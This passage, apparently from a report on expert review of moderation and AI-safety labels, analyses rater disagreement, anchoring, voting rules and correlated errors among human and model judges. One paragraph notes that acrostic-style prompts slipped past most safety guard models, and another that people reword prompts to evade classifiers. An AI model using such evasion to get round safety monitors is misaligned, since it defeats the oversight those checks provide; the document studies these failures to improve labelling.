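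Labels that specialists agreed on through discussion made it easier to judge a model than majority labels did. Krause and colleagues trained a model on sharper images. Measured against the majority labels, it was only slightly better at detecting mild or worse disease, but against the agreed labels its AUC rose from 95.2% to 98.4%. The specialists had discussed their grades on only 3,737 of the development images, about 0.2% of the total, and the developers used these images to choose the model's settings. A safety team with few specialists could similarly reserve them for the labels used to choose between models and leave most training labels to others.

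### Mammograms and later diagnoses

Breast cancer screening programmes can check experts' judgments against later diagnoses, not only against other experts' opinions. If a woman is diagnosed with breast cancer after a clear mammogram, the screening may have missed it. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram and settle any disagreement by discussion or with a third reader.

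*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* checked 257,671 Danish mammograms against tissue samples and two years of follow-up. The first reader found 63.7% of the cancers. Two readers with arbitration found 73.9%, and false alarms were no more common. The extra review removed 28% of the first reader's misses, but about a quarter of all cancers were still missed. Some of those may not have been visible at the time.

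Such a gain is expensive when the condition is rare. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, double reading cost €183,523 more than single reading and found 11 more cancers, six of which had not spread into the surrounding tissue. The extra cost was only about €6 per woman but about €16,700 per additional cancer, because some 2,600 women's mammograms had to be read twice to find one more case. At Zefr, human review avoided one error for every 13 videos because the model was often wrong and more than half the videos were risky, but a queue for rare, grave harms is more like the screening programme.

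A Swedish trial reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading of their mammograms or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read each high-risk scan, and one read each of the others. About 90% of scans needed only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and interim results showed 44% less reading work.

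| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial is strong evidence that a first tier can direct experts' time without lowering overall accuracy. It doesn't compare experts with AI, because at least one radiologist read every scan. It also can't separate the benefit of allocating radiologists better from the benefit of showing them the suspicious areas.

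Even here, the later diagnoses leave some doubt. The figures imply that AI-supported screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening about 5.0. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, cancers diagnosed between screenings should have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000. They fell by 0.2, which could be chance. Many of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later, and some might never have caused symptoms.

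Experts can also be less accurate than the first tier. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested an AI system on 115,973 cases and found it more sensitive than the first reader, the second reader and their decision after arbitration. The system found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.5 for the first reader, but would have recalled 65 women per 1,000 for more tests instead of 55. If radiologists could overrule any of its alerts, they would miss some of the additional cancers. Moderation may have the same problem, since Meta claims that its models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers. A platform should therefore measure which verdicts its experts improve before giving them the final decision on every case.

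These results transfer only partly to harmful content. A tissue sample can confirm cancer, but no later test can show that a hashtag was hateful, because that depends on the rule and how people read it. A few judgments can be checked, such as whether code runs or, if nobody intervenes, whether a person carries out a threat.

The radiologists in a double reading have similar training and answer the same question, whereas a policy specialist may have authority and background that a generalist lacks. Expert review of content could therefore help more than a second reading does in medicine, at least when missing facts or unclear rules caused the doubt. It could also help less, because people reword posts and prompts to get past a classifier, a problem that doesn't arise when radiologists look for tumours.

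### When experts see the first verdict

An expert who knows the first verdict may lean towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* had radiologists read 758 mammograms with and without help from AI. Half of the scans showed cancer. Two radiologists read each scan and discussed it where necessary:

| | Original screening | Study, without AI | Study, with AI |
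|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 379 | 232 | 307 | 284 |
| False alarms, of 379 | 6 | 124 | 53 |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. They also raised 71 fewer false alarms, so their total errors fell from 196 to 148. On this set of scans, this trade is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. In real screening, where cancer is rare, the reduction in false alarms would matter much more. The developers had set the AI to behave like radiologists in ordinary screening, and its advice moved the radiologists toward that behavior.

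The setting affected detection more than the AI did. Radiologists had found 61% of these cancers in the original screening, compared with 81% in the study without AI. This difference fits the prevalence effect, since cancer was far more common in the study than in ordinary screening. An expert's accuracy on a test with many harmful items is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy in a queue where harm is rare.

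The cost of anchoring is easy to estimate if an expert simply accepts the first verdict on a share *a* of items and judges the rest independently. The loss that the expert prevents on each item falls from *C* × (*p* − *e*) to

(1 − a) × C × (p − e)

In the earlier cost example, a $5 review of item 1 had an expected gain of $17.50. If the expert followed the first verdict half the time, the gain would fall to $8.75. If the expert followed it more than 71% of the time, the review would cost more than it saved.

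Anchoring is also hard to detect, because experts who defer to the first tier rarely overturn it, which makes the first tier look accurate. A manager may then cut the review budget. To check for anchoring, a platform can send experts a random sample of escalated items without the first tier's verdict. If experts disagree with the first tier on 30% of those items but overturn only 15% when they can see its verdict, they are probably deferring to it.

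A drawback of blind review is that it hides the first verdict, which can contain useful information. The Swedish radiologists saw the AI's marks, and screening found more cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, which hid the AI's results from two radiologists and used the system as an independent third reader. A scan with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it, and this arrangement did better than conventional reading. A moderation team could similarly have the expert record a verdict before seeing the model's, then reopen the case if the two differ.

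### Time and context

Expert review can also fail because the expert has too little time or sees too little of the case. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) reviews research on moderation decisions shared by people and machines and identifies 14 factors that influence whether human involvement is meaningful. A related project at HIIG, Mahlow's institute in Berlin, lists the presentation of information, personal values, legal liability, economic incentives and the time available among the influences on such decisions. Only some of these depend on the reviewer's expertise, and the employer controls most of the others.

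Studies of careful experts probably overstate how well the same people would judge items in a busy queue. The specialists in Krause and colleagues' study said they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice. Commercial moderators may handle hundreds of items a day, with only seconds for each. Giving experts more time would probably improve their verdicts, but a platform might then have to escalate fewer items to keep the queue short.

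Missing context limits even an expert who has plenty of time. Hakimi and colleagues' expert saw the text of each TikTok comment but not the video, and noted that some comments could not be connected with immigrants without it. Zefr's reviewers watched at most the first minute of a video, so a risky scene after that could not affect their verdict. In such cases, showing the reviewer the rest of the material might remove more errors than finding a better-qualified reviewer.

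## Whether experts agree on the hardest items

Two experts with plenty of time and the same context can still reach different verdicts. If that happens often, the label on an escalated item depends partly on which expert reviewed it, and the expert error rate may be far higher than a platform assumes in its escalation rule. Published figures for agreement among experts on chatbot safety range from little better than chance to almost perfect. Much of that variation comes from differences in the tasks researchers gave the experts.

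### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The lowest agreement figures come from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to messages about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, addiction, eating disorders, ADHD and other problems. The researchers wrote the messages, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. After spending 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences, the psychiatrists each scored every answer alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

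These are the intraclass correlations for a single psychiatrist's scores and for the average of all three:

| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
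| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Every figure in the first column is poor by the usual guidelines, and the factors closest to safety are at the top of the table. Averaging three scores helps, but the average is still a poor measure of harm.

The psychiatrists also disagreed somewhat more on subjects where a mistake could kill someone, though they disagreed a lot on every subject. A psychiatrist's score differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues stress suicide and self-harm, but answers about hallucinations divided the panel as much as those about suicide.

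In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a coherent outlook. The first looked for direct harm and passed most answers that avoided it. The second cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold answer counted as a failure. The third stressed that a chatbot has no information about a user's culture or circumstances, and wanted its answers to state this.

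These outlooks led to the sharpest disagreement, which was over boundaries. The third psychiatrist gave high marks only to answers that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. The first psychiatrist thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help without posing as a therapist, and never scored one below 3.

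Jafari and colleagues conclude that more training or discussion could not resolve such disputes. Discussion assumes that a correct answer exists, but one of the psychiatrists told them, "There's no blood test for a good response." Any agreement reached might also reflect pressure to conform. The researchers add that psychiatrists often disagree even about patients they have met. In field trials of the standard American diagnostic manual, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

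The study gives good evidence that the three psychiatrists applied different standards, but weaker evidence that those standards could not have been reconciled. The dispute over disclaimers reflects a gap in the rule as much as a difference in philosophy. A developer could require every answer to include the reminder, and the first psychiatrist could then apply that rule while still thinking the reminder unnecessary.

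Some of the statistics also make the conflict look deeper than it was. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the paper presents as a sign that one psychiatrist scored high when others scored low. But a constant difference in strictness alone can produce a negative alpha. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, alpha is close to −1, although they never disagree about which of two answers is better. The paper also reports that when the first psychiatrist gave a 4 for boundaries, the third gave a 2 in 163 of 170 cases. But the third gave nearly every answer a 2, so about 157 such cases would be expected by chance.

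The harm scores are hard to interpret. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor, yet it treats the third psychiatrist's average harm scores of 4.7 and 4.8 as a sign of alarm. If 5 meant the least harm, this psychiatrist was the least worried of the three, which would not fit a consistently strict outlook.

Three raters are also too few to separate the effect of a rater's outlook from other individual differences. Jafari and colleagues chose them partly because their specialties and theoretical orientations differed, so a typical team might agree more. No psychiatrist scored the same answer twice, so the study didn't measure how consistent each one was. The messages were synthetic, each answer stood alone, and the psychiatrists gave graded scores instead of deciding whether to block or allow an answer.

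### Three studies with higher agreement

Clinicians agreed much more often in a study of VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) generated 90 conversations in which a language model played the user. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation. All six worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test. They judged whether the chatbot detected signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, was supportive and respected the limits of AI. The possible ratings were best practice, suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, high potential for harm, and not relevant.

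Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, above the researchers' minimum of 0.70 for reliable ratings. All three clinicians agreed on 336 of the 450 ratings, or 75%. When two clinicians differed, though, the most common disagreement (27.5% of the total) was between best practice and high potential for harm. The scoring rule may explain some of these disagreements, because the worst thing a chatbot does determines its rating. A clinician who overlooks one bad sentence can therefore give the best rating where a colleague gives the worst.

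Agreement was even higher in DiagSafe, a benchmark of harmful requests in English and Chinese. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three annotators with experience in AI safety label 236 model responses as safe or unsafe. Before discussing them, all three agreed on 231 of the responses (97.88%).

Agreement fell between the extremes in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses in serious mental health situations and agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

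The table puts the four studies on a more equal footing. The pairwise figures for Bentley and colleagues and for Li and colleagues follow from the numbers of split verdicts:

| Study | What the experts decided | How often two experts agreed | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | A score from 1 to 5 on eight factors | 33% (first and third psychiatrists) | 0.087 to 0.295 |
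| OpenAI | Desirable or undesirable | 71–77% | Not published |
| Bentley and colleagues | One of four ratings on five questions | 83% | 0.77 |
| Li and colleagues | Safe or unsafe | 98.6% | Not published |

### Why the figures differ

OpenAI's 77% includes agreement by chance, so it isn't directly comparable to VERA-MH's 0.77. If half the responses were undesirable, agreement of 71–77% would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If only one in five was undesirable, kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28, in the same range as the psychiatrists' intraclass correlations. The choice of statistic can't explain all the differences between studies, though, because DiagSafe's kappa would be about 0.85 even if only 5% of its responses were unsafe.

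The scale matters at least as much. Suppose a developer converted the first and third psychiatrists' boundary scores to pass or fail. If a 2 is a fail, the third psychiatrist fails at least 332 answers and the first fails none, so they agree on at most 8% of the answers. If only a 1 is a fail, the same scores put them in agreement on at least 97%, because the third psychiatrist's average is too high for more than nine answers to have scored a 1. Kappa would then be zero, since the first psychiatrist still fails nothing, but a team that only wanted to block the worst answers would have very few disputes to settle.

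Rubrics can remove disputes by answering in advance the questions that divide experts. Suppose a user asks for a method of suicide and the chatbot replies only that it can't help. DiagSafe's annotators would label this safe, because their instructions count an explicit refusal as safe. The VERA-MH clinicians would find high potential for harm, because the chatbot offered no crisis resources. The psychiatrists had to weigh the refusal's safety against its coldness themselves, and their differing outlooks led them to different judgments. VERA-MH also addresses the dispute over disclaimers by classifying a chatbot that never mentions being an AI as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. Its clinicians completed a form with 30 specific items and got feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations.

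The studies also differed in their raters and items. Clinicians from one company probably share more assumptions than psychiatrists chosen for their variety. DiagSafe's sample covered 84 kinds of harm, many of them blatant, while OpenAI builds its tests from conversations that are likely to go wrong. The model under test can also change the result, so an agreement figure from last year's model may not hold for this year's. The VERA-MH clinicians were most consistent when rating GPT-4o, and in practice sessions they had agreed less about chatbots that gave longer, more complicated replies. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries in GPT-5's answers and about empathy in Grok-4's.

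Experts therefore agree more when the question is narrower, but a narrower question sometimes leaves out what matters. DiagSafe's labels work well for testing whether a model gives dangerous instructions, but not for testing whether it helps a suicidal person. OpenAI's figure is probably the best guide of the four for an expert queue, because its clinicians made a two-way decision about deliberately difficult cases.

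### Agreement inside the escalation queue

Agreement on a whole dataset says little about agreement on the items that reach experts. Suppose that 90% of items are easy, and two experts would agree on 99% of them. On the other 10%, they would agree only 65% of the time. Overall agreement is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 65%, or 95.6%, which sounds reassuring. But a good trigger sends the experts mostly hard items. If the first tier escalates 80% of the hard items and 2% of the easy ones, 1,000 items divide like this:

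| | Easy items | Hard items | How often two experts would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not escalated | 882 | 20 | 98.2% |
| Escalated | 18 | 80 | 71.2% |
| All items | 900 | 100 | 95.6% |

The better the trigger is at picking out hard items, the less often experts will agree on the items it escalates. If a second expert reviews all 98 escalated items, the two will disagree on about 28, nearly all of them hard, and a third expert who settles the disputes will see only those. Disagreement rates can differ widely between sets of items. In Redwood's project, labellers disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary snippets and 10% of adversarial ones.

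The distinction changes which reviews are worth paying for. Suppose that every item has a right answer, that the experts are equally good and that their mistakes are unrelated. Overall agreement of 95.6% then means each expert is wrong about 2% of the time, while 65% agreement on hard items means each is wrong about 23% of the time. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $50, escalation is worthwhile when the first tier's chance of error is more than 10 percentage points above the expert's. A platform that relied on the overall figure would escalate at 12%, but the right cut-off for hard items is 33%. For hard items between those values, it would be paying for reviews that increase the chance of error or reduce it too little to justify the fee. If experts share some of their mistakes, even 33% is too low.

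A platform can measure how often experts agree by sending a random sample of escalated items to two experts who don't see each other's verdicts. With 200 items, the measured agreement rate would be accurate to within about six percentage points.

### Voting and erring on the side of caution

The simplest way to settle a dispute is to add an expert and take the majority verdict. Taking the more cautious verdict instead means treating an item as harmful if anyone on the panel does. The table compares these rules for experts who each miss 20% of harmful items and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, again assuming that their mistakes are unrelated:

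| Final label | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Misses in 1,000 items, 20 of them harmful | False alarms in the same 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert's verdict | 20% | 5% | 4 | 49 |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 0.7% | 2.1 | 7 |
| Harmful if any of three says so | 0.8% | 14.3% | 0.2 | 140 |

The majority verdict reduces both kinds of error, so it is a good choice when experts differ because one of them made a mistake. The cautious rule nearly eliminates misses but adds about 69 false alarms for each extra miss it avoids. That is reasonable for instructions that could help somebody make a pathogen, since blocking a harmless chemistry answer does little harm by comparison, but clearly unreasonable for a joke about a politician. Redwood used the cautious rule to settle ties in its training data, where an extra false alarm did little damage.

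In some disputes, it isn't clear which label is the cautious one. A chatbot that keeps reminding a suicidal user that it is only an AI may prevent unhealthy reliance, or it may drive away someone who has nobody else to talk to. Jafari and colleagues point out that these mistakes harm different people. A strict standard may be worst for users with little access to professional care, while a lax one may be worst for users in acute crisis. Somebody has to decide which mistake is worse before a cautious rule can be applied.

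Majority voting also works badly when experts differ in outlook. If 60% of a company's specialists would allow an item and 40% would remove it, a randomly chosen panel of three will remove it 35% of the time. Identical posts would get different verdicts depending on who was on the panel. Even a panel of 15 would go against the majority of specialists 21% of the time. Averaging graded scores has a similar problem. If one psychiatrist gives an answer a 4 and another gives it a 2, the average is 3, which neither thought it deserved.

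### Discussion and senior decisions

Unlike a vote, discussion lets experts share what they noticed. In an experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, crowd workers did a task with known answers, deciding whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a place. Those who discussed their disagreements became more accurate. Workers who only looked at the item again, or learned that others disagreed, did not improve detectably, although these comparison groups had only about 25 people each. The benefit seems to come from exchanging reasons.

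Groups that attributed their disagreement to missing context were more likely to settle on the correct label after discussion, while groups that said the case needed expertise were more likely to settle on a wrong one. Discussion can help laypeople notice a phrase that some of them overlooked, but it can't supply knowledge that none of them has. The same presumably applies to three policy specialists discussing a virology protocol.

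Workers in the experiment gave their final answers privately and could choose "irresolvable", which gave some protection against conformity. When a group started out split two to one, it settled on the majority's original answer only about half the time. Expert panels could copy both protections, which matter even more when one member manages another.

Discussion takes experts' time, and higher agreement afterwards doesn't prove higher accuracy. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two medical experts checked the facts in AI-written summaries, which took them about six minutes per fact. After they discussed their disagreements, kappa rose by about 0.11 to 0.17 in the next round. They may have corrected each other's misunderstandings or adopted the same habits, right or wrong. A third doctor decided the remaining cases.

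Letting a senior person decide is quicker and suits disputes in which that person has knowledge or authority that the others lack. OpenAI's leaders used their authority to overrule the reviewers who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge account to the police. When the others lack knowledge, the right person depends on what they need to know. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) sends disputed medical claims to medical professionals, who use their clinical judgment, and to fact-checkers, who compare each claim with authoritative publications. A fact-checker may be the better choice for a wrong dose, and a clinician for advice that is accurate but unsuitable for the patient.

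If seniors have neither advantage, their decisions add little. Every panel in the VERA-MH study included a psychologist with a doctorate, whom Bentley and colleagues treated as the expert. Panels split two to one in 113 cases, and the psychologist was in the minority in only seven. If each member had been equally likely to dissent, that number would have been about 38. Letting the psychologist decide every case, instead of taking the majority vote, would have changed fewer than 2% of the 450 labels.

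### Changing the rule

When experts understand an item equally well but still read the rule differently, the best response may be to change the rule. In *Judgment Sieve*, people who disagree about an item discuss it mainly to write a guideline for similar items, and only secondarily to decide the item itself. Writing a guideline takes more effort than voting but can prevent later escalations.

Patterns in the disputes show which rules need work. The VERA-MH clinicians disagreed most, 34% of the time, about whether a chatbot had properly guided the user to human care, and Bentley and colleagues suggest clarifying that part of the rubric. Disputes scattered over many rules are more likely to be careless mistakes, which a new guideline would not fix.

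A new rule does not resolve a conflict of values, so whoever writes it needs the authority to choose and should say openly what they chose. The labels then measure compliance with a stated policy, and critics can dispute the policy itself.

### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can also store every expert's verdict without resolving the disagreements. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of AI advice on lung cancer, had two oncologists independently label 50 cases and explain their reasoning, and kept their disagreements as data about where clinical judgments differ. Jafari and colleagues go further and recommend that experts state their outlook before they start, so that each label has a record of the standard behind it.

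A live system still has to act on a disputed item, and jury learning is one way to reach a decision without hiding the disagreement. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. A moderator then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings, and combines the results into a verdict. It can also show how each predicted juror voted and the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the outcome.

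When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for toxic comments, they included nearly three times as many non-White jurors as the original dataset and over 30 times as many non-binary ones. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. There was no independent standard for judging whether the new verdicts were better, but the change shows that choosing the judges is a policy decision, one that people make without noticing when they use a majority vote.

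The method fits disputes about values, such as what counts as harassment, where the people affected have a claim to be heard. It is a poor fit for factual disputes, such as whether a synthesis route works, because the answer does not depend on who is on the jury. The method also predicts jurors' votes from their past ratings, so the predictions may be wrong for a new slur or kind of attack.

### What a forced consensus hides

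Most datasets publish one label per item and discard the individual votes. *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015) examined a medical text collection in which three experts had marked how drugs, diseases and other terms were related. The final version contained only relationships that at least two experts had marked, so its users couldn't see how many others a single expert had found. When the researchers compared the expert labels with a crowd's, some differences arose because the guidelines didn't cover the case, and others because the experts were wrong. Users can't tell from a single label which items have either problem.

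Other procedures drop the hardest items. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), which tested AI on the records of patients with a blood cancer, a senior haematologist ruled on questions where two annotators disagreed. If both annotators abstained, or the haematologist did, the study dropped the question. That is reasonable when the goal is to compare a model with a known answer, but the score then covers only questions that experts felt able to answer. The study also recorded whether each dispute would have changed the patient's treatment. A harm team could usefully do the same, separating disputes that would change what happens to a post from those that would change only its recorded category.

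The loss matters most when a developer compares failure rates. Suppose three experts review 1,000 outputs from a model. All three call 10 outputs harmful, and they split on another 30. A majority calls 12 of those 30 harmful, so the published failure rate is 2.2%. The rate would be 4% if one expert's vote were enough and 1% if the verdict had to be unanimous. A new version of the model that scores 1.8% might be safer, or its panel might have been slightly more lenient. Publishing all three rates would show readers that the 0.4-point difference between the versions is much smaller than the 3-point range caused by the experts' disagreement.

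## Errors that remain after escalation

A wrong label can survive escalation because nobody sent the item to an expert or because the expert got it wrong. The residual error is the sum of the two:

residual error = (1 − escalation rate) × selective risk + escalation rate × expert error rate

Suppose a first tier judges 10,000 items and gets 500 wrong. It escalates 1,000 items, which contain 300 of the errors. The other 9,000 items contain the remaining 200, a selective risk of 2.2%. The final number of errors then depends on the experts:

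| Expert error rate | Errors on escalated items | Errors on all other items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 5% | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 20% | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 30% | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| 40% | 400 | 200 | 600 |

Suppose the first tier mislabels 300 of the 1,000 escalated items and 200 of the items that are not escalated. If experts err on 5% of the items they review, 250 errors remain, and four-fifths of those are on items the experts never saw. Halving the experts' error rate would remove 25 errors, while a trigger that put 50 more of the first tier's errors among the 1,000 escalated items would remove 50. If experts err on 30% of the items they review, they are no better than the first tier was on the same items, and above that rate they make the labels worse.

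The miss rate can also be high when the total is low. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 items are harmful. The first tier removes 20 of these, escalates 70 and leaves up 10. If experts miss 10% of the harmful items they see, they leave up another seven. The 17 misses are 0.17% of all items but 17% of the harmful ones.

### What double labelling misses

Having two raters label every item and escalating their disagreements should reduce the number of errors that never reach an expert. Suppose the question is yes-or-no and each rater errs independently with probability *e*. They disagree when exactly one errs, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Both err with probability *e*², and the item is then not escalated because they give the same wrong answer. If *e* is 5%, they disagree on 950 of 10,000 items and agree on the wrong label for 25.

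Raters' mistakes are usually correlated, though. If the correlation is ρ, the two probabilities become:

both wrong = e² + ρe(1 − e)

disagreement = 2(1 − ρ)e(1 − e)

With *e* still at 5%, 10,000 items divide as follows:

| Correlation between mistakes | Disputed items | Items on which both raters are wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 25 | 90.5% |
| 0.2 | 760 | 120 | 92.4% |
| 0.56 | 418 | 291 | 95.8% |

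Even if the expert settled every dispute correctly, the errors in the third column would remain. As the correlation rises, agreement improves and the expert has fewer cases to review, but the number of these hidden errors grows almost twelvefold. A manager who watched only the agreement rate would wrongly think the labels were getting better.

Raters can make the same mistakes without consulting each other. Suppose that two raters each err on 1% of easy items and 41% of hard ones, and that one item in ten is hard. Each is wrong on 5% of items, but both are wrong on about 1.7%, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Hard items often contain something easy to overlook. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts separately checked texts for contradictions and then discussed the ones they disagreed on. Of the labels they changed, 69% went from no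 contradiction to a contradiction. If one expert can easily overlook a contradiction, both sometimes will, and they won't discuss the text because their labels agree.

Shared training and shared rules also lead reviewers to make the same mistakes. Labellers who learn from the same ten examples can misread a rule in the same way, and a shared instruction misled both reviewers of the Kishida reply.

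### Shared mistakes among models

Language models have even more in common, including much of their training data and often the prompt. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a safety dataset, accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. A majority vote of the three was right on 68% of those items, slightly less than the average single judge.

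Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. If a reference label is wrong, every judge who gets the item right appears to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues tested for this by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. But the weaker judges make so many errors of their own that the result may not hold for the stronger ones.

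Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 people. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items. They were wrong on 9.1% of these, whereas the rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones, and that human panels were roughly twice as independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

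Using models from different developers only partly solves the problem of shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check product descriptions, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the models in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors came from two different developers. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open models (a correlation of 0.07) than with each other. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so a system that escalated every disagreement between a frontier model and a small one would send about 35% of items to experts.

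Attackers can also find mistakes that safety judges share. In the Chinese benchmark by Yang and colleagues, some prompts ask for an acrostic, a text in which the first characters of the lines spell out a message. None of the seven guard models caught more than 27% of the unsafe answers to either type of acrostic prompt, and such answers made up about a quarter of all unsafe answers to disguised questions. Several of these guards used as a first tier would often agree that such an answer was safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found kinds of request on which safety judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. When every other judge misjudged an item, the remaining judge usually did too, and one judge's accuracy fell from 59% overall to 30% on those items.

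### Injuries that Redwood's labellers may have missed

Hidden errors matter a lot when a model almost never fails, as on Redwood's test set, where each classifier missed only two or three of 2,447 labelled injuries.

Suppose that each of a snippet's two labellers independently overlooked 5% of injuries. Both would then overlook 0.25%, or about six injuries, which is more than the number of misses the test was measuring. The true error rate of Redwood's labellers is unknown, but this assumption fits the published disagreements. Overlooked injuries would have caused about 233 disagreements, fewer than the 391 the labellers had. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.2, about 30 injuries would be hidden and the expected number of disagreements would fall to about 188, which also fits. The number of disagreements therefore isn't enough to determine whether the test set contains six hidden injuries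 or 30.

The effect on the results depends on whether the final classifier flagged the hidden injuries. If it missed all six, its true miss rate would be eight in 2,453, or 0.33%, instead of 0.08%. If it flagged them, they would count as false alarms and go unnoticed among the roughly 24,000 harmless snippets it rejected.

An auditor could look for hidden injuries by rereading the snippets that both labellers called harmless but the classifier scored as most dangerous. This would take much less work than rereading everything, but it would not find the injuries that the classifier also missed, which are the ones that make the miss rate look too low. A different model could help find those injuries if its mistakes differed enough from the classifier's.

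The recorded misses are also uncertain. The four classifiers missed four different snippets between them, and Ziegler and colleagues describe only one as clearly injurious. In another, a character says that Logan "didn't look so good last time", which could mean that he was hurt, ill or drunk. The final classifier missed only this snippet and one that hints at a past death. It made no mistakes on a strict reading of "clearly injurious".

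### Random audits of undisputed items

Checking a random sample of undisputed items is the only way to estimate their error rate without relying on a trigger. If a share *p* of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checked items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so a sample with no errors gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*n* on the error rate, a result known as the rule of three.

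Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests of models, and the arithmetic is the same for labels. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 100 takes 299 trials with no errors, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. Smaller samples prove little about rare errors. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a sample of 520 would contain no errors 95% of the time, and a sample of 10,000 would contain none 37% of the time.

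Finding even one error raises the number of audits required:

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Audits needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

At $5 a review, 30,000 audits cost $150,000, and a developer would need new ones after a substantial change to the model, the rule or the traffic. The sampled items must also be largely unrelated. Kaur gives the standard correction for groups of similar prompts, which divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the group size and ρ is now the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 audits are equivalent to about 15,800 independent ones.

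A bound of 1 miss in 10,000 items can also allow a high miss rate among harmful items. If only one item in 1,000 is harmful, one miss per 10,000 items leaves about a tenth of the harmful items undetected.

The auditors must be more reliable than the labels they check. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which studied wrong labels in image collections, gives a way to correct for auditors' mistakes:

true error rate = (observed rate − w) / (1 − w − c)

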